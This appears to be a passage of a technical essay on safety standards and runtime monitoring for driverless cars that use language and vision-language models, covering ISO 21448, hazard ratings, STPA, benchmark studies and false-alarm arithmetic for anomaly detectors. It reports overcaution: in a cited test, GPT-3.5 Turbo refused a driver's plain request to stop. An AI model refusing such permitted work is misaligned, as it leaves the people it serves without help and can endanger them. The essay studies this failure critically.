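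The developer must reduce the risk from both hazardous groups. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the standard's procedure for doing this. The team first identifies what the vehicle could do that would cause harm. If the possible harm and the difficulty of avoiding it are above the lowest class, the team looks for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind it. It then tests the known hazardous scenarios and searches for unknown ones. If the risk is still too high at any stage, the team changes the system or restricts its use, then repeats the process. Monitoring continues after launch, and the team feeds any new findings back into the process.

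*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for an emergency braking system, explains that a hazardous scenario moves from the unknown group to the known one when it is discovered. The car is no safer until someone fixes the problem. For Waymo, flooding in San Antonio made a flooded high-speed road a known hazard, and flooding in Atlanta then exposed a scenario that the company's restriction had missed.

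Counting scenarios is also a poor way to measure progress. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of each group of scenarios shows how many it contains, not how much risk they pose. A team could fix its system's response to a hundred unusual scenes and reduce risk less than by fixing its response to school buses.

No procedure can certify that the unknown hazardous group is empty, because that would require checking a complete list of possible scenarios, and the unknown ones are by definition missing from the list. Extensive test driving doesn't solve this. A scene that occurs on average once in 10 million miles has about a 74% chance (e^−0.3) of never appearing in three million miles of testing. More miles lower that chance but never to zero, and there may be thousands of such scenes. Statistical methods can only estimate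 how much remains unseen.

The scenarios in the group also change, because whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the software version. Waymo's cars may have handled stopped school buses properly until the August 2025 software change. Every update can therefore move scenarios that the team has already checked into or out of the group.

A language model makes the sorting even less stable. If its output is partly random, or changes with small differences in the wording of its input, it may handle a scene well one time and badly the next. In that case, one successful test isn't enough to call the scene safe, and the team has to estimate how often the model gets it wrong.

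ISO 21448 allows some unknown hazardous scenarios to remain. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen describe the method as reducing these scenarios until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. The team has to decide what counts as unreasonable before it tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the team bases its acceptance criteria on the hazard analysis, and that its tests must show that the risk from unknown scenarios also meets them. One common criterion is that the automated system must be at least as safe overall as what it replaces.

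The standard leaves much of this unspecified. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but finds no method or metric for the size of the hazardous group. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behavior", although the definition of a hazard depends on it. Two competent teams could therefore classify the same scene differently. If a car waits at a red light while a police officer waves it through, one team might call that cautious and the other hazardous.

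### An officer at a red light

Suppose an officer is waving traffic through a red light at an intersection as a driverless car approaches. The car's vision-language model (VLM) interprets the officer's gestures and advises a planner, which otherwise stops at red lights.

Hazard analysis and risk assessment, the method in ISO 26262, rates each dangerous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, the chance of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) print the table that turns these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. When severity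 and controllability are both at least 1, the sum of the three numbers determines the level. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total is rated QM (quality management), meaning that ordinary quality control is enough.

In one dangerous event, the officer beckons the cross traffic, but the car misinterprets the gesture as meant for it, enters the intersection and is hit from the side by another car. A reasonable analyst might choose S3 for severity, E2 for exposure because officers direct traffic fairly rarely, and C3 for controllability because nobody is at the wheel and the other driver has no warning. The total is 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. In another event, the officer waves the car on, but it stays put and an impatient driver bumps it from behind. With S1, E2 and C2, the total is 5, which corresponds to QM.

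The arithmetic has a weakness in the long tail, because low exposure lowers a scene's rating and analysts can make scenes rarer by describing them more narrowly. If they split the officer scene into day and night, rain and sun, each version might drop to E1 and the side collision would fall to ASIL A, even though the danger would be the same.

A low rating under ISO 26262 also doesn't rule out further analysis under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its AI component wrongly decides that a road is suitable, the driver may let go when they shouldn't. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated this QM because the driver is still responsible, but severity and controllability were both in class 2, high enough for ISO 21448 to require further analysis. The example is constructed, in that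 they assumed the remaining risk was too high.

The car that stays at the light could block an ambulance, which could be worse than a minor collision. An analyst who considers only collisions would miss this hazard. Many technical standards tie risk to physical harm, and Nolte and colleagues note that broader definitions also count flawed interactions with emergency responders.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better at finding such problems. Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that all worked as designed, as Waymo's prediction software and its feature for making way for buses apparently did. STPA has had its own standard, SAE J3307, since 2025, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The German paper *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch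 systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) notes that an annex of ISO 21448 also presents STPA as a way to find triggering conditions, then tries the method on an autonomous vehicle.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. Here the officer directs the car, the VLM advises the planner, and the planner controls the steering and brakes. They then take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out four ways, which look like this for the command "go through the red light":

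| How the command can be unsafe | In the officer scene |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The officer waves the car on, but it stays at the light and blocks a fire engine |
| It is given when it causes a hazard | The car goes, although the officer was beckoning the cross traffic |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The car goes three seconds after the wave, when the officer has already raised a hand to stop it |
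| It lasts too long or not long enough | The car stops halfway across, or treats the next red light as suspended too |

The last step is to find out how each of these could happen. The car might go too late because the VLM took two seconds to answer and the planner set no expiry time on the answer. It might fail to go because the planner's red-light rule overrode the VLM's correct advice. A team can then write requirements that address these causes, such as making permission to go lapse when the cameras can no longer see the gesture. The collision behind Waymo's November recall fits the table's last row, except that the command that ended too soon was to stop.

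Both methods depend on people imagining what could go wrong, but STPA has an advantage in unforeseen situations because it starts from the car's commands, which are far fewer than the scenes the car could meet. "The car goes when it should not" covers a burst water main and a loose horse even if nobody thought of either. The advantage is greatest when the VLM can only choose from a short list of maneuvers. If it can send the planner any sentence, the analysts can't list every possible command. STPA also doesn't rank what it finds, so a team will probably want the ratings too, to decide what to fix first.

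### Hazards that come with language

Some failures in the officer scene are specific to language models or are much more likely with them.

The VLM might report an object that isn't there. For example, it could report an officer at an empty intersection with a broken signal because broken signals and officers often appear together in its training text. An ordinary detector can also report things that aren't there, but it doesn't usually add a plausible account of their intentions.

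A car that uses a vision-language model (VLM) might see a scene correctly but misjudge who has authority to direct it. A pedestrian waving thanks, a construction worker and a police officer can make nearly the same gesture, and the car should obey only some of them. A system without a language model could make the same mistake, but developers add a VLM largely to make this judgment, so they are likely to trust its answer.

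Late answers are the most predictable hazard, since an officer can change an order while the VLM is still working on the last one.

The model might refuse to answer, because developers train chatbots to decline requests that seem harmful or illegal, and driving through a red light is normally illegal. Refusing is safe for a chatbot, but a car that gets no answer is still moving or blocking the intersection.

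Finally, a model's answer might change when only the wording of the input changes. "An officer is directing traffic; should the car proceed?" and "The light is red and an officer is present; may the car enter?" describe the same scene, but a model could answer yes to one and no to the other. Nolte and colleagues explain that the nonlinearity that makes machine-learning models powerful can also turn a slight change in the input into a large change in the output. Fixing the prompt helps, but the wording can still vary if part of the input comes from a passenger, a remote agent or another model's description of the scene.

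In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) examined the hazards of passengers' instructions to SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator and accepts instructions in ordinary language. They combined SimLingo's functions, including rejecting dangerous instructions, with nine driving situations such as overtaking and reversing. Hazard analysis usually looks at what happens when a function fails, but they also added "safe events", which record what should happen when the instruction is a good one. This is useful because a car that refused every instruction would pass any test of whether it rejects dangerous ones.

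However, the nine situations are ordinary maneuvers, and none involves an officer, a flood or a fire. Yu and colleagues also justify accepting safe instructions partly because SimLingo would otherwise get penalty points on its benchmark. A stronger reason on a real road is that the instruction may be a request to stop.

People may also manipulate a model's inputs on purpose, a hazard that ISO 21448 leaves to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

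### Thirty spoken commands

Researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover saw several of these hazards when they tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*). The speech recognizer Whisper turns the driver's words into text. A language model takes this text and a prompt describing the scenario, then picks a script that operates the vehicle, such as "stop" or "change to the left lane".

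The researchers tested four language models with the same 30 commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. Someone spoke every command live into a laptop microphone, and the models kept no memory of earlier runs. They then compared each model's choice with the one Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules would make.

| Language model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreed with keyword rules |
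|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (model only) | 105.07 s | 19 of 30 |

The delays are measured from speech to script, except for the Gemini mean, which covers only the language model. At 30 meters per second, a car would travel 55 meters during GPT-3.5 Turbo's average delay and more than three kilometers during Gemini's longest. Speech recognition alone took between 1.19 and 1.63 seconds on average, so even with an instant language model the system would have taken more than a second on average. The researchers dropped a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow to test.

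When the driver said "Stop here please" at an intersection, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models stopped, and so would the keyword rules. Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment, meaning that the model's behavior did not match human values and intentions. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one sentence whether the model treated the request as improper or as something it couldn't do. Either way, a request to stop shouldn't have to go through a language model.

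The agreement figures are harder to interpret because, as Feakins and colleagues warn, the keyword rules are not a measure of correctness. In one of their examples, "Please speed up", the rules and all four models selected a change to the left lane. This counts as full agreement, although the driver had asked only for more speed.

In some cases a model picked a sensible action without receiving the command. In the Gemini run, Whisper transcribed "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you", and the model still chose to stop. A tester who scored only the action would record a success. In another case, the driver said to slow down and move to the right lane, but Whisper passed the model an empty string, and Claude Opus 4.5 changed to the left lane. The failure started in the speech recognizer, but a safe system would have continued as before or asked the driver to repeat the command.

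Thirty commands are enough to show that these failures can happen, which is all Feakins and colleagues say they set out to show, but not to estimate how often they happen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which produced the refusal, was also an old model by then and was included because it is Talk2Drive's default.

Their conclusion that models that reason step by step are entirely unsuitable for vehicles goes too far. It is based on two general-purpose models, one that was very slow and another that they abandoned. Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA designed for driving, kept its reasoning within the usual 100-millisecond limit, at least on a workstation graphics card.

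In the study, Feakins and colleagues also tried to argue, step by step, that a language-model feature would not steer too late. They addressed delays caused by slow computing under ISO 21448 and delays caused by value misalignment under ISO/PAS 8800. They could not complete either part of the argument. Slow computing fits within ISO 21448, but most of the models they measured were too slow for safe steering. They found only a few short sections on alignment in ISO/PAS 8800.

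Those sections suggest, among other things, adversarial testing, an ethical framework and "value specification". In practice, specifying values for a language model often means telling it in plain text how to behave. This is a weak safeguard if you don't trust the model, because the same model has to interpret and follow the instruction. Feakins and colleagues also could not establish how a safety monitor would work for such a system. They found nothing in the standards about whether a model that answers one moment at a time keeps a consistent picture of the scene from one answer to the next, which it would need to do to remember an officer's order.

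### A model built by someone else

Most of the gaps are harder to close because the carmaker didn't build the model. Feakins and colleagues separate "upstream" work, in which an AI laboratory trains a general-purpose model, from "downstream" work, in which a carmaker puts it in a vehicle. The refusal came from a tendency the model acquired upstream, and it became a hazard once the model was in a vehicle. The laboratory had little reason to treat that tendency as a safety defect, because an unnecessary refusal from a chatbot is merely a nuisance.

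ISO/PAS 8800 has a full clause on training data, including what the data must contain and how to verify them. A carmaker can meet these requirements for its own recordings of officers at intersections, but not for the web data used to train a licensed model. If the language model runs on a server outside the car, the standard covers its interactions with the vehicle but not its development. If a copy is installed in the car, the model falls within the standard's scope, but the carmaker still has no more information about its training.

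Standards already cover parts from suppliers, and carmakers are used to demanding evidence with them. Ramesh describes DL-SPICE, guidelines from the US carmakers' research council under which suppliers of AI components are expected to hand over their development and testing records. This works when the supplier builds the component for cars, but it is much less clear that an AI laboratory with many other customers would open its training records to a single carmaker.

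The carmaker can still choose the model, test it on driving tasks, adjust it with further training (fine-tuning), and surround it with monitors and limits. But Feakins and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in unintended ways, even when the data look harmless. A team that fine-tunes a model to recognize hand signals should therefore repeat its tests for refusals and invented objects, and do so again whenever the laboratory supplies a new version. The team should also insist that the version in the car can't change without its approval.

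### Does the risk come from the AI or from the road?

Safety engineers disagree about whether AI should have its own safety standards. Nolte and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, argue that current standards separate AI problems too sharply from non-AI ones. They say much of the risk comes from the open world and would exist however engineers built the system.

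Their example is a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. If nobody specified that the car must slow down where parked vehicles could hide a person, it will drive too fast whether it runs a hand-written program or a neural network. The hazard, the safety goal (don't hit people) and the missing requirement are the same in both cases. The AI matters only at the next step, when the team has to add hidden areas to the labels in the training data. Nolte and colleagues therefore want teams to analyze the car's behavior first, without reference to technology, and then ask which faults, weak sensors or AI components could cause it.

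They also point out that the standards and laws define AI differently. The definition in the EU's AI Act is broad enough to include a sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules. The definition in ISO/PAS 8800 includes only models that human knowledge does not completely define. A planner with hand-written rules for officers would fall outside ISO/PAS 8800, though it could cause the same collision as a VLM.

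By contrast, Abbaspour and colleagues worry that AI components with a low rating escape scrutiny, and they want teams to apply ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 together. A combined analysis takes more work, and teams can end up working only to satisfy the three documents. But it would catch components that a team had wrongly set aside.

A practical way to settle the dispute for a particular hazard is to ask whether a system without AI would face it in the same scene. For misread authority the answer is largely yes, since any system has to work out whom the officer is waving at. The flood and school-bus recalls also suggest that such hazards can arise without a language model, since their filings don't mention one. The refused stop, however, came from the model, because the intersection and the polite request to stop were both very familiar and a few lines of keyword rules handled them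 correctly. Answers that change with the wording also come from the model, and an analysis of the open world would never have found either hazard.

Nolte and colleagues are right about the order of the work, but the part they leave for later is larger for language models than their example suggests. ISO/PAS 8800 is compatible with their order because it also begins after the vehicle-level hazard analysis. They say it lacks a method for connecting the vehicle level to the AI component level. For example, "Do not enter the intersection unless the officer is waving at this car" is a clear enough requirement for the vehicle, but each team still has to work out how often the VLM may misjudge a gesture, and across how many ways of describing it.

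## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

A requirement such as "do not enter the intersection unless the officer is waving at this car" helps only in situations the team has thought of. For other situations, the car needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system's inputs or outputs during driving and can trigger a safer response, for example by slowing the car, calling the language model or starting a fallback. To do this, the monitor must first detect which scenes are unfamiliar. Researchers who build driving models have mostly skipped this detection step. Guo and Su point out that methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) scenes exist, but evaluations of vision-language-action models (VLAs) for driving don't include them.

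### Scores built from familiar driving

Most detectors reduce a scene to one number, an anomaly score, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. They differ in how they calculate the score.

One common score is a distance. A neural network turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, its features. Engineers record the features from many familiar drives and then measure how far a new image lies from them, usually with the Mahalanobis distance,

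s = √[(z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)].

Here *z* is the new image's features, *m* is their average over the familiar drives, and Σ is the covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, *s* is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 scores 3. With several features, an unusual combination of individually ordinary values can also score high. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) applies this formula to a robot VLA's internal signals just before they become a movement. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a similar distance with a check on whether the robot's successive plans agree.

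The formula models familiar scenes as one roughly oval cloud of points, a crude approximation for city driving. An alternative is to store the familiar examples and find the closest match to each new scene. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) divide each image into 256 patches, convert the patches to features with a general-purpose vision model, and compare these with the features of patches from familiar drives. A patch without a close match triggers the alarm and shows where in the image the problem is.

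Distances work well when something looks new, such as an elephant or a snow-covered road, but less well when familiar objects are in a new arrangement, because the features may capture the objects but not their layout. Developers can address this by training a detector on labeled examples of the changes it should find. *VLA-Scope* (2026) does so for OpenVLA, a model for robot arms, using seven types of change chosen in advance, but nobody has such examples of a truly unforeseen scene.

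Disagreement among models can also serve as an anomaly score. Engineers train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes the models toward the same answer only in familiar scenes, so their answers can differ elsewhere. For example, five models might choose stopping points within half a meter of each other at an ordinary red light but 20 meters apart at a flooded underpass. Running five copies of a 10-billion-parameter VLA in a car is impractical, so *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to one model's parameters and measures how much the resulting actions differ. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and the score stays low if, for example, all five misread an officer's wave in the same way.

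The reconstruction-error method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on familiar scenes, the network rebuilds those well and strange ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy serves as a score for how unfamiliar the scene is. This too is mainly a test of appearance. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that autoencoders can rebuild some OOD inputs too well. A row of ordinary cones across a freeway seems a likely example, since the network only has to copy cones and asphalt.

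None of these scores measures what a scene means. An image of an officer raising a hand at a green light may be close to thousands of familiar images.

### Traffic lights on a truck

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of asking a language model whether a scene makes sense. The paper starts from two failures of Tesla cars. In one, a truck ahead was carrying unlit traffic lights, so the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. In the other, cars braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The software had correctly recognized a traffic light and a stop sign, so it is hard to blame any one component. Elhafsi and colleagues call such scenes semantic anomalies, meaning misleading combinations of individually familiar things.

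They rebuilt both scenes in the CARLA driving simulator and added a third type, in which something like an elephant or a boat appears in the next lane. Twice a second, an object detector listed what was in view, with short descriptions such as "on a billboard". A program put the list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, which reasoned about whether anything on it could cause unsafe or unexpected behavior. For comparison, they ran a Mahalanobis detector and SCOD, which estimates the uncertainty in a single network's output.

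| | Language model | Mahalanobis | SCOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard, caught | 94% | 31% | 13% |
| Traffic light on a truck, caught | 84% | 47% | 63% |
| Strange object, caught | 100% | 67% | 7% |
| False alarms, all drives | 22% | 21% | 7% |

The language model did best where familiar objects were in misleading settings, as its designers had hoped. SCOD scored only 7% on strange objects because the network it monitored had been trained on everyday photos. Those photos include elephants and boats, so objects that were unusual on a road were not new to the network.

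The scoring method favored the language model. It counted an anomaly as detected if the model raised an alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view, but it counted false alarms check by check. At two checks a second, a 22% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes mistook a real stop sign for a picture of one. When Elhafsi and colleagues gave the language model correct descriptions, it detected every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

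The language model's dependence on the object detector's text also makes it a poor check on the cameras. In a separate test of whether the monitors could tell when the detector had made a mistake, the language model caught 9% of the errors and SCOD caught 80%, both with false-alarm rates above 40%. A team that wants to catch detector errors as well as the failures the language model can detect needs both kinds of monitor.

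These scenes became a standard test. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) used them to test a fast detector that alerts a slower language model. Ronecker and colleagues showed them to GPT-4o, a much newer model that could look at the images directly, and scored every frame. GPT-4o flagged only 33% of the anomalous frames, and 12% of those with a stop sign on a billboard, with false alarms in 3% of normal frames. Much of the drop from 92% overall probably comes from scoring every frame, which is stricter. Which count is fairer depends on how early the car needs the warning, since one flagged frame is enough if it comes in time.

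The researchers' own nearest-match detector grouped patches into whole objects and filtered out small fragments. It detected 44% of the anomalous frames, with 17% false alarms. The version without grouping sometimes flagged an anomalous scene for the wrong reason. For example, it flagged the truck with the traffic lights but not the lights themselves. The truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which did not appear in the familiar drives.

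### Asking in a more structured way

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to detect unusual traffic scenes with a vision-language model (VLM). The simpler way is to show the VLM the image and ask, "Is this traffic scene anomalous? Yes or No." In the longer procedure, called SAVANT, the VLM first describes the scene in four passes, covering the street, the signs and barriers, the movable objects, and the weather and light. A fifth query then gives it the image and those descriptions and asks whether the scene is anomalous.

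The photos came from CODA, a collection of unusual scenes from real roads. Because the test set of 1,020 photos was balanced, the false-alarm rates below can be calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| Model and method | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one question | 62% | 16% | 2.6 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, full SAVANT with tuned prompts | 90% | 14% | 17.8 s |
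| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, one question | 48% | 39% | 1.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned | 91% | 3% | 0.08 s |

The structured questions detected far more anomalies without extra false alarms, but took almost 18 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car. Brusnicki and colleagues then used the procedure to label training images and fine-tuned a small open model to detect anomalies in one step. That model outperformed every other model they tested and was fast enough for a car, at least on their hardware.

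The score in the last row should be discounted somewhat. Gemini drafted the labels for the test images, and two people then reviewed and corrected them. The small fine-tuned model learned from about 4,000 images labeled the same way, so its score partly measures how well it reproduces Gemini's labeling. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images. The fine-tuned model is an ordinary classifier of known kinds of anomaly, and it can also encounter scenes unlike anything in its training. The untuned Gemini model is less prone to that problem but slower.

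Some methods use language with much less computation. In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They compare the match for a phrase such as "hazard on the road" with the match for "normal driving scene" and treat the difference as a hazard score. The method doesn't require a written answer or a list of objects, but they tuned its threshold on clips with labeled hazards, so it also depends on hazards that somebody has already collected.

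### Scenes that look normal

Single photos can't test situations whose meaning depends on what people are doing to each other or what happened a moment ago. Brusnicki and colleagues left changes over time out of SAVANT because VLMs had handled them poorly in earlier trials. Many other benchmarks focus on odd objects. *AD4AD* (2026), for instance, compares eight visual detectors on AnoVox, a simulated dataset that mostly shows single anomalies such as an animal on the road.

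In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) built a harder test from simulated driving videos and a few real ones. For example, one clip shows a child running away from a guardian, and a matching normal clip shows a child walking calmly beside one. They ran 11 detectors and scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The best detector reached 57.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two methods based on distance from normal features scored about 38%, worse than guessing, because the socially odd scenes looked ordinary.

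They also tested a VLM with 4 billion parameters on 220 anomalous and 80 normal frames. When they asked whether anything dangerous or unusual needed immediate attention, it reported danger in every frame. When they asked what the car should do, its answers flagged a problem in 64% of the anomalous frames and 81% of the normal ones.

No detector in this test was good enough to use, which is discouraging for detecting changed meanings because this test comes closest to the example of the officer at the green light. But the model was small and saw only one frame at a time, and a larger model with video might do much better. The safety question also makes a yes likely, and some of the anomalies, such as a bag left on the pavement, don't call for any action.

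*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks whether the car acted appropriately, rather than whether the scene is odd. A vision-language model receives a video that stops before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. A rule then compares this with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, the method caught 77% of the inappropriate actions, with 12% false alarms. A simpler monitor that judged the video in one step caught 54%, with 7% false alarms.

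Comparing the car's motion with the action that a vision-language model (VLM) identifies as right suits cases like the Waymos that passed stopped school buses, where the scene was ordinary but the car responded wrongly. It also avoids alarms about strange scenes that the car is handling well. But the VLM has to identify the right action, which is the main difficulty in an unforeseen situation, and because the comparison uses motion that has already happened, it may come too late to prevent harm.

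### Setting the threshold

Any unfamiliarity score needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and conformal prediction is a popular way to set one because it makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes the procedure for a two-armed robot. Engineers set aside a calibration set of normal runs and record the highest smoothed score in each. They then choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, α, and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile, the value that a fraction 1 − α of the calibration scores don't exceed. They use one score per run because neighboring moments in a run are correlated. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also uses one score per run for this reason.

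For the guarantee to hold exactly, the quantile needs a small correction. With *n* calibration runs sorted from lowest to highest score, the threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 runs and α = 1%, *k* is 990. If a new normal run resembles the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 possible positions among them. Only the top ten are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction and therefore treats its error rate as approximate. The formula also shows how much data a strict threshold needs. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a team needs at least 9,999 normal runs.

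The argument works for any score, including a useless one. A detector that gave each run a random number would also have a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of novel scenes. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms in familiar conditions without ensuring that the detector raises an alarm in unfamiliar ones.

Even the guarantee about false alarms assumes that a new run is equally likely to land anywhere among the calibration runs. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new run in among the calibration runs would not change the odds. A new city, a wet winter or a worn sensor breaks it. For example, Elhafsi and colleagues set the threshold of the Mahalanobis detector in their experiment so that 5% of observations on normal drives would cause false alarms. On the drives with staged anomalies, the detector gave false alarms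 in 37% of the observations in which no anomaly was in view.

Reversing the method can guarantee detection. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates its monitor on examples of what it should catch, so that the monitor misses something in at most a share α of new runs. The guarantee holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with those examples. A carmaker could get such a guarantee for floods like the ones it has recorded, but not for unforeseen situations, because nobody can collect a representative sample of them. The same limit applies to robots. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) calibrates separately on successes and on known failures so that it can label the remaining runs out-of-distribution (OOD), but does not assume that the guarantee extends to those runs.

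The guarantee also holds only on average across all conditions. If a tenth of the calibration drives were in rain, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate overall could have a 10% rate in rain and none in dry weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found only one earlier conformal method aimed at adverse driving conditions, and that method's published results pooled all conditions. A team that wants a guarantee for rain needs enough rainy drives to calibrate on those alone.

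Adaptive versions recover part of what a changing world takes away. A standard rule adjusts the working error level after each run:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here *eₜ* is 1 if run *t* set off a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Each false alarm lowers the working level, which raises the threshold, and runs without false alarms gradually lower it again. The working level can't drift far below 0, where the detector never raises an alarm, or far above 1, where it always does, because the rule pushes the level back. Over many runs, the false-alarm rate must therefore settle at α, even if conditions keep changing.

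The rule requires someone to establish afterward which alarms were false, and it controls only the long-run average. It could adapt as a fleet goes from summer into winter, but it does not help the first time the fleet encounters a flooded street.

### About 105 false alarms for each true one

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most of a detector's alarms can be false, because novel encounters are rare. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is novel and that the detector catches 95% of those. In a million encounters, it catches 95 of the 100 novel ones. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms, or about 105 for each true one.

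If each mile counts as one encounter, the detector in a fleet that drives two million miles a week would catch 190 novel scenes, miss 10 and raise about 20,000 false alarms each week. If the cars stopped at every alarm, a passenger on a five-mile trip would have about a 5% chance of an unnecessary stop. Each stop could also cause a rear-end collision or block a fire engine, so the fleet could easily be more dangerous with the detector than without it. To have only one false alarm for each true one, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%.

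Published detectors are further from that than the example suggests. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 as a monitor that checks the road once or twice a second. On video from a British hazard-perception test for learner drivers, it caught 77% of the hazards but raised false alarms in 47% of normal cases. The table applies the same arithmetic to several detectors, again assuming that one encounter in 10,000 is novel.

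| Detector | Caught | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 7B model (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 91% | 3% | about 350 |
| GPT-4o, frame by frame (Ronecker and colleagues) | 33% | 3% | about 900 |
| Gemini with SAVANT (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 90% | 14% | about 1,500 |
| Check against the expected action (Adejumo and colleagues) | 77% | 12% | about 1,600 |
| Nearest match by object (Ronecker and colleagues) | 44% | 17% | about 3,900 |
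| Cosmos-Reason1 on video (Runwal and colleagues) | 77% | 47% | about 6,000 |

These figures are rough because the tests use different units (photos, frames and video clips) and because the normal cases in some of them may be more confusing than an ordinary mile of road. But the false-alarm rates would have to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands to change the conclusion.

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is also a misleading target because novel scenes are rare. Runwal and colleagues aimed for at least 80% precision and report that their monitor reached 82.8% in a test on still photos, 79% of which showed damaged roads. On the video test, where hazards were less common, precision was 37.8%. On a road where one encounter in 10,000 is novel, it would be about 0.02%. A safety case that includes a detector's precision should therefore also include how common the anomalies were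 in the test.

Accuracy can also be misleading. Runwal and colleagues found that compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter raised its accuracy on the video test from 60% to 69%. However, the compressed model labeled nearly everything normal and caught only 10.6% of the hazards.

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row, as *Imagining Recovery* does and Runwal and colleagues recommend. This mostly removes brief false alarms, because a billboard that confuses the detector now will probably still confuse it half a second later. Since errors at successive moments are not independent, requiring three alarms in a row won't cut a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million, as it would if they were. Waiting also delays the response to real danger, such as when a car is approaching water.

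A more promising approach is to make alarms less disruptive. A car could respond to a single alarm by slowing down a little or running a better check that takes longer, and stop completely only when the evidence is stronger. A hundred false alarms for each real emergency might then be tolerable, which they would not be if each one stopped the car in traffic.

### Asking a model whether it is out of its depth

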